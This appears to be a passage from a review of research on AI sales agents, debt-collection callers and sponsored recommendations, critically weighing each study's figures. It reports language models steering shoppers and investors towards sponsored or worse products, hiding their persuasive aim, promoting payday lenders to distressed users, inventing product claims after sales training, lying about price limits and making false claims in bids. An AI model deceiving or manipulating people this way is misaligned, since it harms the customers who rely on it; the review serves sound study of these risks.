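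Javo's customers may also have placed larger orders. For a 29 per cent share to produce the 16.9 per cent, their orders would have to be about 30 per cent larger than those of GPT-5.2's customers. The trial recorded order values, but the results do not include them. Tannenbaum had expected revenue to differ by only 1 to 4 per cent.

The figures also imply that GPT-5.2 did worse than no agent. If visitors without an agent spent 100 on average, those offered Javo spent 110. That is 16.9 per cent more than visitors offered GPT-5.2, who must have spent about 94 (110 / 1.169), or 6 per cent less than visitors without an agent. The margins of error are wide, so the true effect might be close to zero. Even that would be surprising, since a 2023 chatbot raised sales in the trial by Fang and colleagues. The greeting may have annoyed visitors, but Javo used the same greeting and would have had to make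 up for that loss too. Tannenbaum had both groups in the trial and could settle the question by publishing the direct comparison between GPT-5.2 and no agent.

The 21.6 per cent difference in conversion is easier to believe because almost the same share of visitors chatted with each agent (8.07 and 8.06 per cent), so the two groups of chatters should be alike. The difference also fits GPT-5.2's weaker selling behaviour in the transcripts. But it comes from the same data as the doubtful visitor counts.

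The 10.0 per cent gain over no agent is possible but high. If customers who chat with the agent account for 29 per cent of revenue, their spending would have to rise by about a third, twice the effect that Fang and colleagues found among customers who had asked for help. Many of the websites also came from Tannenbaum's own client and agency network, and he chose types of business whose customers ask many questions. The gain should be smaller for a shop whose customers ask few, such as one that sells batteries.

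### When AI calls about unpaid debts

A debt collector, like a salesperson, tries to get a commitment from someone who may not want to give one. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers to phone people who had missed a monthly payment. The AI callers recovered less money than the human callers.

The first of the study's two designs is a randomised experiment that tests what happens when AI makes the first few days of calls. Each month, the lender picked a random 10 per cent of the larger debts of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. AI called half of these borrowers from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and human callers took over on the sixth. Human callers called the other half from the start.

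The second design shows what happens when AI keeps the case. The lender left almost all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of remaining principal to AI permanently, while people took over the larger ones by day 6. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden change in repayment at the cut-off should be due to the caller. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Choi and colleagues checked five characteristics of the loans and borrowers and found no sudden change at the cut-off in any of them.

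They measured success as the share of the overdue amount that the lender had recovered by a given day:

share recovered = payments so far, discounted to day 2 / amount overdue on day 2

Discounting here reduces a payment's value by about 0.066 per cent for each day of delay, because the lender could have lent the money to someone else. The table shows by how many percentage points AI fell behind human callers.

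| Days after the due date | AI for the first few days, then people | AI permanently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9 | −4 |
| 5 | −12 | not given here |
| 10 | −2 | not given here |
| 30 | −0.8 | −9 |
| 360 | −0.7 | −5 |

By day 5 of the experiment, human callers had recovered about half of the overdue money and AI about 38 per cent. Once people took over the AI's calls, most of the gap closed within days. But almost a year of human calls did not close the last 0.7 percentage points, only about 1 per cent of the money, which four days of AI calls had caused. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments.

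Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with AI does lasting harm that contact with a person would not. They compared it with two kinds of less effective human call. Borrowers first called at a weekend initially paid 1.5 points less, and those first called by an inexperienced person paid 1.1 points less, but both groups caught up within days. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the initial gap with AI was at least six times as large. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an equally ineffective person might have done the same lasting harm.

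The permanent 5-point gap comes from very small debts, so it may not apply to larger ones. The first few days are also hard to interpret, because the paper gives the share of debts just above the cut-off that AI handled as about 80 per cent in one place and 20 per cent in another. From day 6, people handled all of these debts.

### Why borrowers paid people more

On the first day of calls in the experiment, human callers phoned each borrower 29 per cent more often than AI did. They were also more likely to phone the borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, which puts the borrower under social pressure. In April 2022, the lender stopped calling emergency contacts before day 5. AI's shortfall through day 4 then shrank from 13.3 to 9.4 points, so these calls probably explain part of the gap but not most of it.

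Choi and colleagues compared the conversations themselves by looking only at the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on AI than on a person. But after an adjustment for the time of day, AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. The promises aren't directly comparable, because AI accepted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers also accepted promises to pay the next day. That difference doesn't affect the count of actual payments, and the share of borrowers who paid on the day of the call was 18 points lower after talking to AI.

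Promises to AI also seemed to mean less. Borrowers who made a promise to a person were 25 points more likely to pay that day than borrowers who spoke to a person without promising. With AI, the difference was only 13 points. Borrowers chose whether to promise, so this doesn't prove that a promise to a machine is less binding, but it is a plausible explanation. In an experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (*AI in Debt Collection*, 2026) similarly found that participants thought contact with a human collector was fairer and more likely to make people give something in return. Participants also felt more stigma with a human collector, which may be another reason people pay human collectors sooner.

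A better AI caller did not bring in more money overall. The lender upgraded the software five times during the study and ran old and new versions side by side. The biggest improvement, in 2021, raised the amount recovered through day 5 by 3 points, but human callers then recovered 3 points less on day 6 because the borrowers who were easier to collect from had already paid. A shop can overestimate its agent's effect in the same way if it credits the agent with orders that its staff or website would have got a day later.

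Choi and colleagues found that AI earned the lender less than human callers did, even after subtracting the humans' pay, except on smaller debts, where the two were about equal. They did not count the cost of recruiting and training people or of developing the AI.

### What kind of AI made the calls

The lender's AI callers, introduced in 2018, were much simpler than current sales agents. Each call followed a script with four stages: confirming who was on the line, stating the debt, responding to the borrower and closing. The software sorted whatever the borrower said into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or claiming to have paid already, and gave a reply that fitted the category. It had no category for shouting or complaints about the calls, so it responded to these by moving on to the closing words. The scripts stayed the same however late the payment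 was, and the voice was easy to recognise as synthetic.

All the debts in the analysis entered collection before December 2022, so the study provides little evidence about how well a current language model would collect debts or sell. Its findings about promises may still apply to newer models, because they could depend on whether the borrower knows that the caller is a machine rather than on how well the machine talks.

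Other software has done much better at the same task. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two randomised trials with a loan collection firm, in which the AI did not reveal what it was. It collected 49 to 94 per cent more than human staff when it was told to be friendly to slightly late borrowers and negative to repeatedly late ones. With the wrong tone it did worse than the staff, because it followed its instructions even when they didn't suit the borrower. These results and those of Choi and colleagues can both be right, because the scripts were different and borrowers who don't realise they are talking to a machine may take a promise to it more seriously.

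Developers are now building debt collectors on language models, with mixed results in tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, found that the models tend to concede more than human negotiators. *Everyone is unique* (2026) introduces a benchmark that gives debtors different personalities, and most existing models succeed in less than 75 per cent of cases. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, trained a Thai voice agent that can speak only approved sentences. This keeps the agent within the law but, like the Chinese lender's scripts, limits how far it can adapt to a borrower. These three tests of the software do not show how much money it would collect from real borrowers.

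## Steering shoppers towards what the seller wants to sell

Live trials mostly measure how much an agent sells. A seller also cares which products the agent sells, because some earn more profit and some manufacturers pay for promotion. Suppose the furniture shop earns €40 on the chair that suits a customer best and €90 on one that suits her less well. If the agent recommends the second chair and she buys it, the shop earns €50 more from the same number of orders.

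### One model with two jobs

Human salespeople and search engines that sell advertising have the same conflict of interest, but shoppers can spot their influence more easily than a language model's. Zac and Gal point out in the online magazine ProMarket that shoppers used to get information from separate sources and could decide how much weight to give each. A search engine found reviews, an influencer endorsed a product, and a marketplace ranked products by sales and relevance.

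An advertisement on a search page has its own space, so a shopper can scroll past it or block it, although many people have trouble recognising advertisements even there. In a conversation, one model answers the shopper's question, picks the products and describes them. It can favour a product by describing it at greater length or leaving out a drawback, and the shopper has no separate advertisement to skip. She also can't see the seller's instructions to the model or the products it left out.

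### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a model can steer shoppers towards sponsored products. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US each chose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $3 and $10. Without the participants' knowledge, a program randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw to be the sponsored ones, so these were on average no better or worse than the others.

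Some participants used a search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The rest talked to a chatbot based on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek v3.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Each catalogue search gave the chatbot five books, one of them sponsored. The table shows the results, with the detection score and the change after debriefing explained below.

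| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
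| Chat, model told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

A random pick would be a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap could be chance. Telling the model to persuade made a very large difference, and all five models did about equally well.

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that participants chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when the model tried to persuade them as when they used the search page. But the search page barely worked as advertising, since 22.4 per cent of its users chose a sponsored book, a rate statistically indistinguishable from random choice. The chat with neutral descriptions is a better comparison, because only the model's instructions differ. In that chat, 73.2 per cent of participants chose an unsponsored book. When the model was told to persuade,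 that share fell by 34.4 percentage points, or nearly half.

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the labels and the warning, but with groups of about 400, the true effect could plausibly be anything from nothing to a reduction of about 12 points. The researchers also ran the labelled version in February 2026, a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so they did not randomly assign people between the two. Even after a clear warning, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book, which is discouraging for laws that rely on labelling. The labels didn't change how the model argued, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

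### What the readers noticed and what they kept

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. When the model persuaded openly, only 22.3 per cent of participants noticed any bias, but those who did named the right books about 80 per cent of the time. When it hid its aim, 14.6 per cent noticed bias.

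The low score in the labelled group is surprising, because the labels disclosed the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice. Some may also have felt "bias" was the wrong word for promotion they had been told about.

Hiding the aim lowered the risk of detection but also weakened the effect. Sponsored choices fell from 41 to 21 points above the random rate, so a seller who wants to stay unnoticed loses about half of the gain, at least with these instructions.

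Participants could then keep their book or take $1. Between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created real interest, reasoning that people who had merely given in would have taken the money.

The test is not sensitive enough to support that conclusion. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two thirds of participants gave theirs up for a dollar, so most people in every group cared little about their choice. Persuasion changed the choices of only 34 to 39 per cent of participants, depending on the comparison. If those people had been 10 percentage points less likely to keep their book, the share of the whole group who kept theirs would have fallen by less than 4 points, too small a drop to detect with groups of this size.

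The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the three persuasion groups, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. It also fell by 3.2 points in the chat with neutral descriptions, where there had been no attempt to persuade. Participants were therefore probably reacting in part to hearing that the study was about manipulation. This would also explain why the labelled group, which had known about the sponsorship from the start, reacted as strongly as the others.

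### Playing down the alternatives

To study how the models persuaded, Salvi and colleagues had three other language models check every book description for eleven techniques, and counted a technique only when all three found it. The table shows how much more often the models used some of these techniques in favour of the sponsored books when they were free to persuade openly.

| Technique | Difference (percentage points) |
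|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise for the sponsored book | 96 |
| Linking the sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes | 65 |
| Caveats or warnings about the other books | 55 |
| Flat, minimal descriptions of the other books | 42 |
| Provably false praise for the sponsored book | 3 |

The sponsored books also got 67 more words each on average. Provably false praise was rare, so a filter that checks only for false claims would miss nearly all of the steering.

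The techniques that played down the alternatives best predicted whether a reader chose a sponsored book. Readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose one when the model attached a caveat to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than when it treated both kinds alike. The difference was 19 points when it described only the unsponsored books flatly, and 12 points when it linked only the sponsored books to the reader's tastes. Praise had no reliable association with the reader's choice.

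These figures are correlations, so they don't show that an agent can sell one product by sounding unenthusiastic about the others, though that is plausible. The model picked its techniques in response to each reader. If a reader loves thrillers and the sponsored book is a thriller, the model can easily find reasons why the other four books won't suit her, but she would probably have picked the thriller anyway. The result for praise is also weak because the model praised the sponsored book in almost every conversation, which left very few conversations without praise for comparison. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

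The books were cheap, and the participants spent none of their own money. They also had only one session, so a disappointing book could not make them trust the chatbot less the next time. The study sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would aim each book at the readers most likely to enjoy it, which could make the persuasion more effective but also less harmful. One of the three researchers had received a research grant from eBay, which had no role in the study.

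### The worse of two funds

The book experiment can't show whether steering left readers worse off, because nobody knows which book each of them would have enjoyed most. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, therefore used a choice with a right answer. Participants received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to invest in an index fund every time. They then chose between two funds that followed the same index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each deposit and 9 per cent of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3 per cent. For each deposit,

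final value = (deposit − order fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

Both funds grow at the same rate, so which one is better depends on the size of the deposit and not on how the index performs. With a deposit of 100, the amount before growth is 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for Fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 for Fund B. With a deposit of 50, it is 43.7 for Fund A and 42.7 for Fund B. Fund B is better for deposits of 67 units or more.

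A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini advised some of the investors. The researchers randomly chose which fund it had to promote and gave it no arguments to use. In a separate test with neutral instructions, it identified the better fund 99 per cent of the time, so it could usually identify when it was promoting the worse one. Other investors got advice from people who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the adviser had to promote.

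| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary people on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial advisers on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot raised correct choices by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and cut them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot had a larger effect than ordinary people in both directions, by 9.9 and 13.6 points respectively. Professional advisers came closer to matching the chatbots, but only 200 investors talked to one. The chatbots' remaining lead over professionals is of borderline statistical significance for the better fund and could be due to chance for the worse one.

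In the bank version, another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but this made no detectable difference to how they responded to the advice. They didn't know which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for it. The result shows that a vague disclosure has little effect. Greubel and colleagues didn't test a specific one, such as "the bank earns more if you choose Fund A", which might have made the chatbot less persuasive.

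A chatbot could mislead even a group of investors who mostly chose well on their own. Among those with deposits of at least 67 units, 87.7 per cent chose the better fund without advice, but only 48 per cent did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. But many of these investors may not have understood the fees. Among people with smaller deposits, for whom Fund A was better, only 28.1 per cent chose correctly without advice. Together, the two figures for unadvised investors imply that about four in five took the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for large deposits. People who rely on such a rule may be easier to sway than people who have calculated the fees.

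The investors also had little reason to do the calculation, because at the index's average growth rate the worse fund cost them less than 9 pence. Someone choosing a pension has far more to lose and might check the advice more carefully, although real fees are also harder to compare.

A bank could easily miss the harm if it relied on customer ratings. Investors who talked to the neutral chatbot rated their satisfaction 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

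### Spending more without getting more

Zac and Gal tested how AI advice affects the price people pay. They gave 265 participants €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. Participants used either ordinary online search or help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the steering version, at over €1 on average. Chatbot users and searchers bought products with about the same Amazon ratings. Participants trusted the chatbots less than ordinary search and found the task harder with them, so liking the chatbots does not explain the extra spending.

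Zac and Gal offer two explanations. Amazon's search tends to show best sellers, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. The version with steering instructions also used slightly more positive and emotional language. One chatbot asked a participant looking for a black T-shirt, "wouldn't you want to go for something that feels a little more premium?"

The brand explanation matters because a model that has read more about famous brands could lead shoppers to pay more even without instructions from a seller. But Zac and Gal's article gives no margins of error, and with about 66 people per group, they could be wide. Ratings are also a rough measure of quality, because a buyer may give a €6 shirt five stars for being good at that price. The more expensive shirts may have been slightly better in ways the ratings don't show.

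### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. By 31 August, they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers to date and ads in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the number of countries as 83, and the number of advertisers in late August as 20,000.

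Adults on the free plan and the inexpensive Go plan may see a labelled advertisement below ChatGPT's reply. OpenAI is also testing one that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the company selects them:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching advertisements.
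2. A language model, separate from the one that writes the reply, reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check each candidate's relevance, the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's rules.
4. An auction decides which advertisement appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the advertisement.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the auction as a second-price auction based on relevance as well as bids. In the basic form of such an auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid.

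OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the answers and never see users' conversations with ChatGPT. The system may use past chats to choose advertisements if the user has personalisation turned on. ChatGPT has no access to an advertisement unless the user shares it. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company "will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

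As of May 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep its assistant Claude free of ads, sponsored links and unrequested product placements. Google already shows ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, its advertisements are more like the neutral placement in the book experiment than the persuasive chat, and should influence choices far less, because the model talking to the shopper isn't instructed to sell. But users can't check whether the description is accurate. In Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything*, Salvi argues that the promise is hard to trust unless the company structurally separates advertising from answers and lets outside auditors inspect the model. OpenAI says it has separated advertising from answers in this way.

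In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported that the advertisements had no effect on its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. These early results can't settle whether ChatGPT's answers were independent of the advertising. Most readers in the book experiment didn't notice when the model steered them, so OpenAI would see steady trust either way.

OpenAI's rules are also changing quickly. At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics" such as health and politics. By August, it allowed some advertisers in health and finance. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four rule changes since March. OpenAI still says that it shows no ads next to conversations about personal health. Users can now also message some advertisers through their ads, and the promise about ChatGPT's answers does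 not cover the advertisers' replies.

It also doesn't cover influence that nobody pays OpenAI for. Swissinfo reports that companies are rewriting their websites so that assistants will recommend them, and that consumer groups worry about fake reviews on sites such as Reddit. Advertisements can also reach an assistant through the outside tools it uses to look things up, which *Ads for Agents* (2026) set out to measure. Such an advertisement could be in the text the model reads before it answers, and running ads on separate software doesn't protect against that.

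### Assistants with instructions to favour a sponsor

OpenAI's promise applies to ChatGPT. A travel site or shop that builds its own assistant on a language model writes the assistant's instructions, which can name sponsors. In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 23 models with such instructions and found that most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the tests with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

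In the main test, the model works for a flight-booking site that has a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the model sees two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47 per cent of conversations on average, ranging from 17 per cent for Phi-4-mini to 81 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o recommended it in 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 61 per cent.

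When users said they wanted to book the cheaper flight, the open models still brought up the sponsored one in 42 per cent of conversations. In 72 per cent of those cases, they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

The worst results came from a test in which the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans, and the user described serious money problems. The open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 conversations, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. GPT-4o promoted harmless products much less often. When a user had a maths problem, it promoted a sponsor's study tool only 4 per cent of the time.

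The payday figures may be somewhat too high because a program counted every reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the model advised against such loans. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies by hand and put the resulting error below 2 per cent, but that sample is too small to establish this. Even if none of the 30 was wrong, the true error could be close to 10 per cent. The payday figures would still be very high after a correction of that size.

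Small technical choices can change the results much more. In an early version of the flight test, the model that judged the replies used up its text limit on private reasoning and never gave a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 per cent. Maier and colleagues found two similar errors, each of which shifted a result by tens of percentage points. None of their twelve models is among the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. However, the five models in the book experiment, which were among the most advanced of their time, also followed instructions to favour a sponsor.

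Maier and colleagues found a simple defence. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent with the open models and from 53.0 per cent to zero with the OpenAI models. A table makes the model give the same facts about every option, so it can't easily play down the cheaper flight. But the shopper has to think of asking for one, and the model has to have information about the alternatives, as it did in this test. A furniture shop's agent that has only the shop's own catalogue can't include a rival's chair in the table.

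## False claims, unauthorised offers and pressure

The models rarely gave provably false praise in the book experiment, where they had other ways to steer readers. An agent has more to gain from a false claim when the only product it can sell lacks something the customer wants.

### How a sales target can reward a false claim

A developer can train an agent to make false claims without asking for them. Suppose the furniture shop trains its agent on conversations that ended in an order. The customers are tall, and the chair suits people up to 1.80 metres. In the first 1,000 conversations, the agent gives the right limit 900 times and wrongly says 1.95 metres 100 times. Customers place an order in 20 per cent of the conversations with the right limit and 30 per cent of those with the wrong one.

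| Round | False claims per 1,000 conversations | Orders after a false claim | Orders after the truth | Share of training examples with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 180 | 14% |
| 2 | 143 | 43 | 171 | 20% |
| 3 | 200 | 60 | 160 | 27% |

If the agent copies the mix of examples it trains on, it will give the false limit in more than half of its conversations after six rounds. False claims would become rarer if the shop counted only orders that customers kept as successes to train on, and more than a third of the misled buyers returned their chairs.

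Real training is more complicated than the example, because a false claim may not raise sales and developers have usually trained a model to be honest before a shop gets it. But the example fits what happened to Javo, which followed store policy less well after training on replies that moved customers towards a purchase.

### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model read Amazon descriptions of electronics and wrote one-paragraph sales pitches, with instructions to encourage people to buy while staying true to the description. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated customers, who chose between two pitches for the same product. The customers couldn't ask questions, so the task was closer to writing advertisements than to selling in conversation.

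El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned only from the pitch that most customers preferred. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. GPT-4o then checked pitches for 1,024 new products and flagged any pitch that seemed to misrepresent its product.

The researchers did all this with two sets of customers. Customers in the first set had short biographies, some based on film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Those in the second had only an age, sex, education, income and the type of area they lived in. In the table, 50 per cent in the third column means the trained model did no better than the untrained one.

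| Model and training | Customers | Choices won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Biographies | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | Biographies | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Biographies | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Biographies | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
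| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Demographic profiles | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Llama, text feedback | Demographic profiles | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Demographic profiles | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Demographic profiles | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.24% |

The paper's headline pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 points and flagged pitches by 5.7 per cent, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and flagged pitches by 14.0 per cent. Each "sale" was a customer's choice between two pitches for the same product. Every customer had to buy, so the training changed which pitch won, not how much people bought.

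The 14 per cent rise is from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more flagged pitches per thousand. Even that is doubtful, because in two of El and Zou's three runs of the check the rate was 2.54 per cent both before and after training. The whole rise comes from the other run, in which the untrained model scored unusually low. The untrained model's rate also differs between the two halves of the table (2.28 and 2.44 per cent), although the customers did not help write its pitches.

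Training for sales probably made the pitches slightly less honest, since all eight comparisons point the same way. The best evidence is Llama's rise from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent with the second set of customers, which appeared in all three runs of the check. That rise amounts to about 12 more pitches out of 1,024, which could still be chance.

The link between lying and selling is much weaker than the paper suggests. With the first set of customers, rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's flagged pitches by more than half but added almost no sales. With the second set, text feedback gave Qwen one of the largest sales gains in the table with almost no extra misrepresentation. If false claims were the main reason for the gains, sales should have risen more in the first case than in the second.

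A test with people also fails to link the sales gain to false claims. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, and people preferred the version by Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent). This suggests that the sales gain carries over to people, though the paper overstates its certainty by treating 925 choices from 38 people as independent. But at a rate of 2.6 per cent, only about one of the trained model's 49 descriptions would have contained a flagged claim, so people must have preferred its writing for some other reason.

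GPT-4o's instructions add to the uncertainty because it had to judge whether a pitch recommends, justifies or plays down deceptive conduct, which is only an indirect test of whether the pitch itself is false. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 sampled pitches, so it seems to have applied the instructions as intended. In one clear case, the untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material of a Garmin watch case. After training with text feedback, the model's pitch described the case as "soft and flexible silicone", a material the product description doesn't mention.

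El and Zou also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI's safety checks rejected a job on election speeches but accepted one on sales pitches. The checks would therefore not have stopped a shop from training a model purely on what sells.

### Haggling over a hidden price limit

A salesperson who haggles usually knows something the buyer doesn't, such as the lowest price the shop will accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied what models do with such knowledge, mainly in tests involving groceries and soap. If a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2, any price in between benefits both, and they share a gain of $1.

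In every negotiation, the same model played both buyer and seller. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two. The researchers varied which side knew the other's limit, and a side that didn't know it got only a range. GPT-5.2 then rated how honestly the better-informed side spoke about its own limit, on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, 2 meant withholding information, and 4 meant full openness.

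| Model | Honesty of a seller that knows both limits (0–4) | Seller's share of the gain when both know | Seller's share when only the seller knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 48% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 44% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 50% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 43% | 42% |

All five models misled the buyer but didn't benefit from it. When only one side knew both limits, that side got a smaller share of the gain than it did when both were equally informed, whether it was the seller or the buyer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the uninformed side opened with an offer beyond the other side's limit in about two thirds of trials, because it didn't know that limit. The informed side conceded more, perhaps because it could see that a deal was possible.

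A lot of ordinary haggling can earn a low honesty score. In one example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price", as many market traders would. In another, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed its minimum price was about a dollar higher than it was, which is plainly a lie. A second judge model ranked the experiments almost identically but distinguished misleading from lying differently, so the exact scores matter less than the fact that they are all low.

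The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its share of the gain. Training it as a seller moved the price in its favour by 35 or 47 per cent of the gain, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty by up to 0.72 points. With the more aggressive method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer paid more than the goods were worth to it. When trained as a buyer, the model also got better prices and became less honest. When one model learned to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14 per cent of the gain.

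This is stronger evidence than Moloch's Bargain that training for profit reduces honesty, because the drop is larger and appears for both roles and at higher price levels. But it comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. People are also much less likely than a small model to pay more than a stated limit, and customers can't haggle in a shop with fixed prices. Messages seem to have mattered to the trained seller too. In one condition, removing them cut the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal from 63 to 2.5 per cent, though its prices stayed high.

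### Competing for the same customer

Larger models also make false claims when they compete, even without extra training. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, bid for work from a client played by GPT-4o. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and delivery times. The client saw only the bids, and a separate copy of GPT-4o that could see the profiles counted false claims. Nobody told the bidders to deceive, yet 84 to 94 per cent of their single-message bids contained at least one false claim, with three or more per bid on average.

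Giving the models explicit permission to deceive slightly raised the number of false claims but made little difference to how often they won. They won more often when they could review a session and rewrite their own strategy. After one such revision, GPT-5 won 48 per cent of bids, up from 6 per cent, and the share of its messages with false claims rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is the winning strategy under competition.

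That conclusion goes too far, because the revision also let each model study its rival's bid and learn what the client liked. Models told to revise their strategy honestly also won often, and Gemini won every time. Yet the "honest" versions of Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, while versions given no guidance made fewer than four. The paper interprets this difference as more intense rhetoric, although it defines the measure as a count of false claims.

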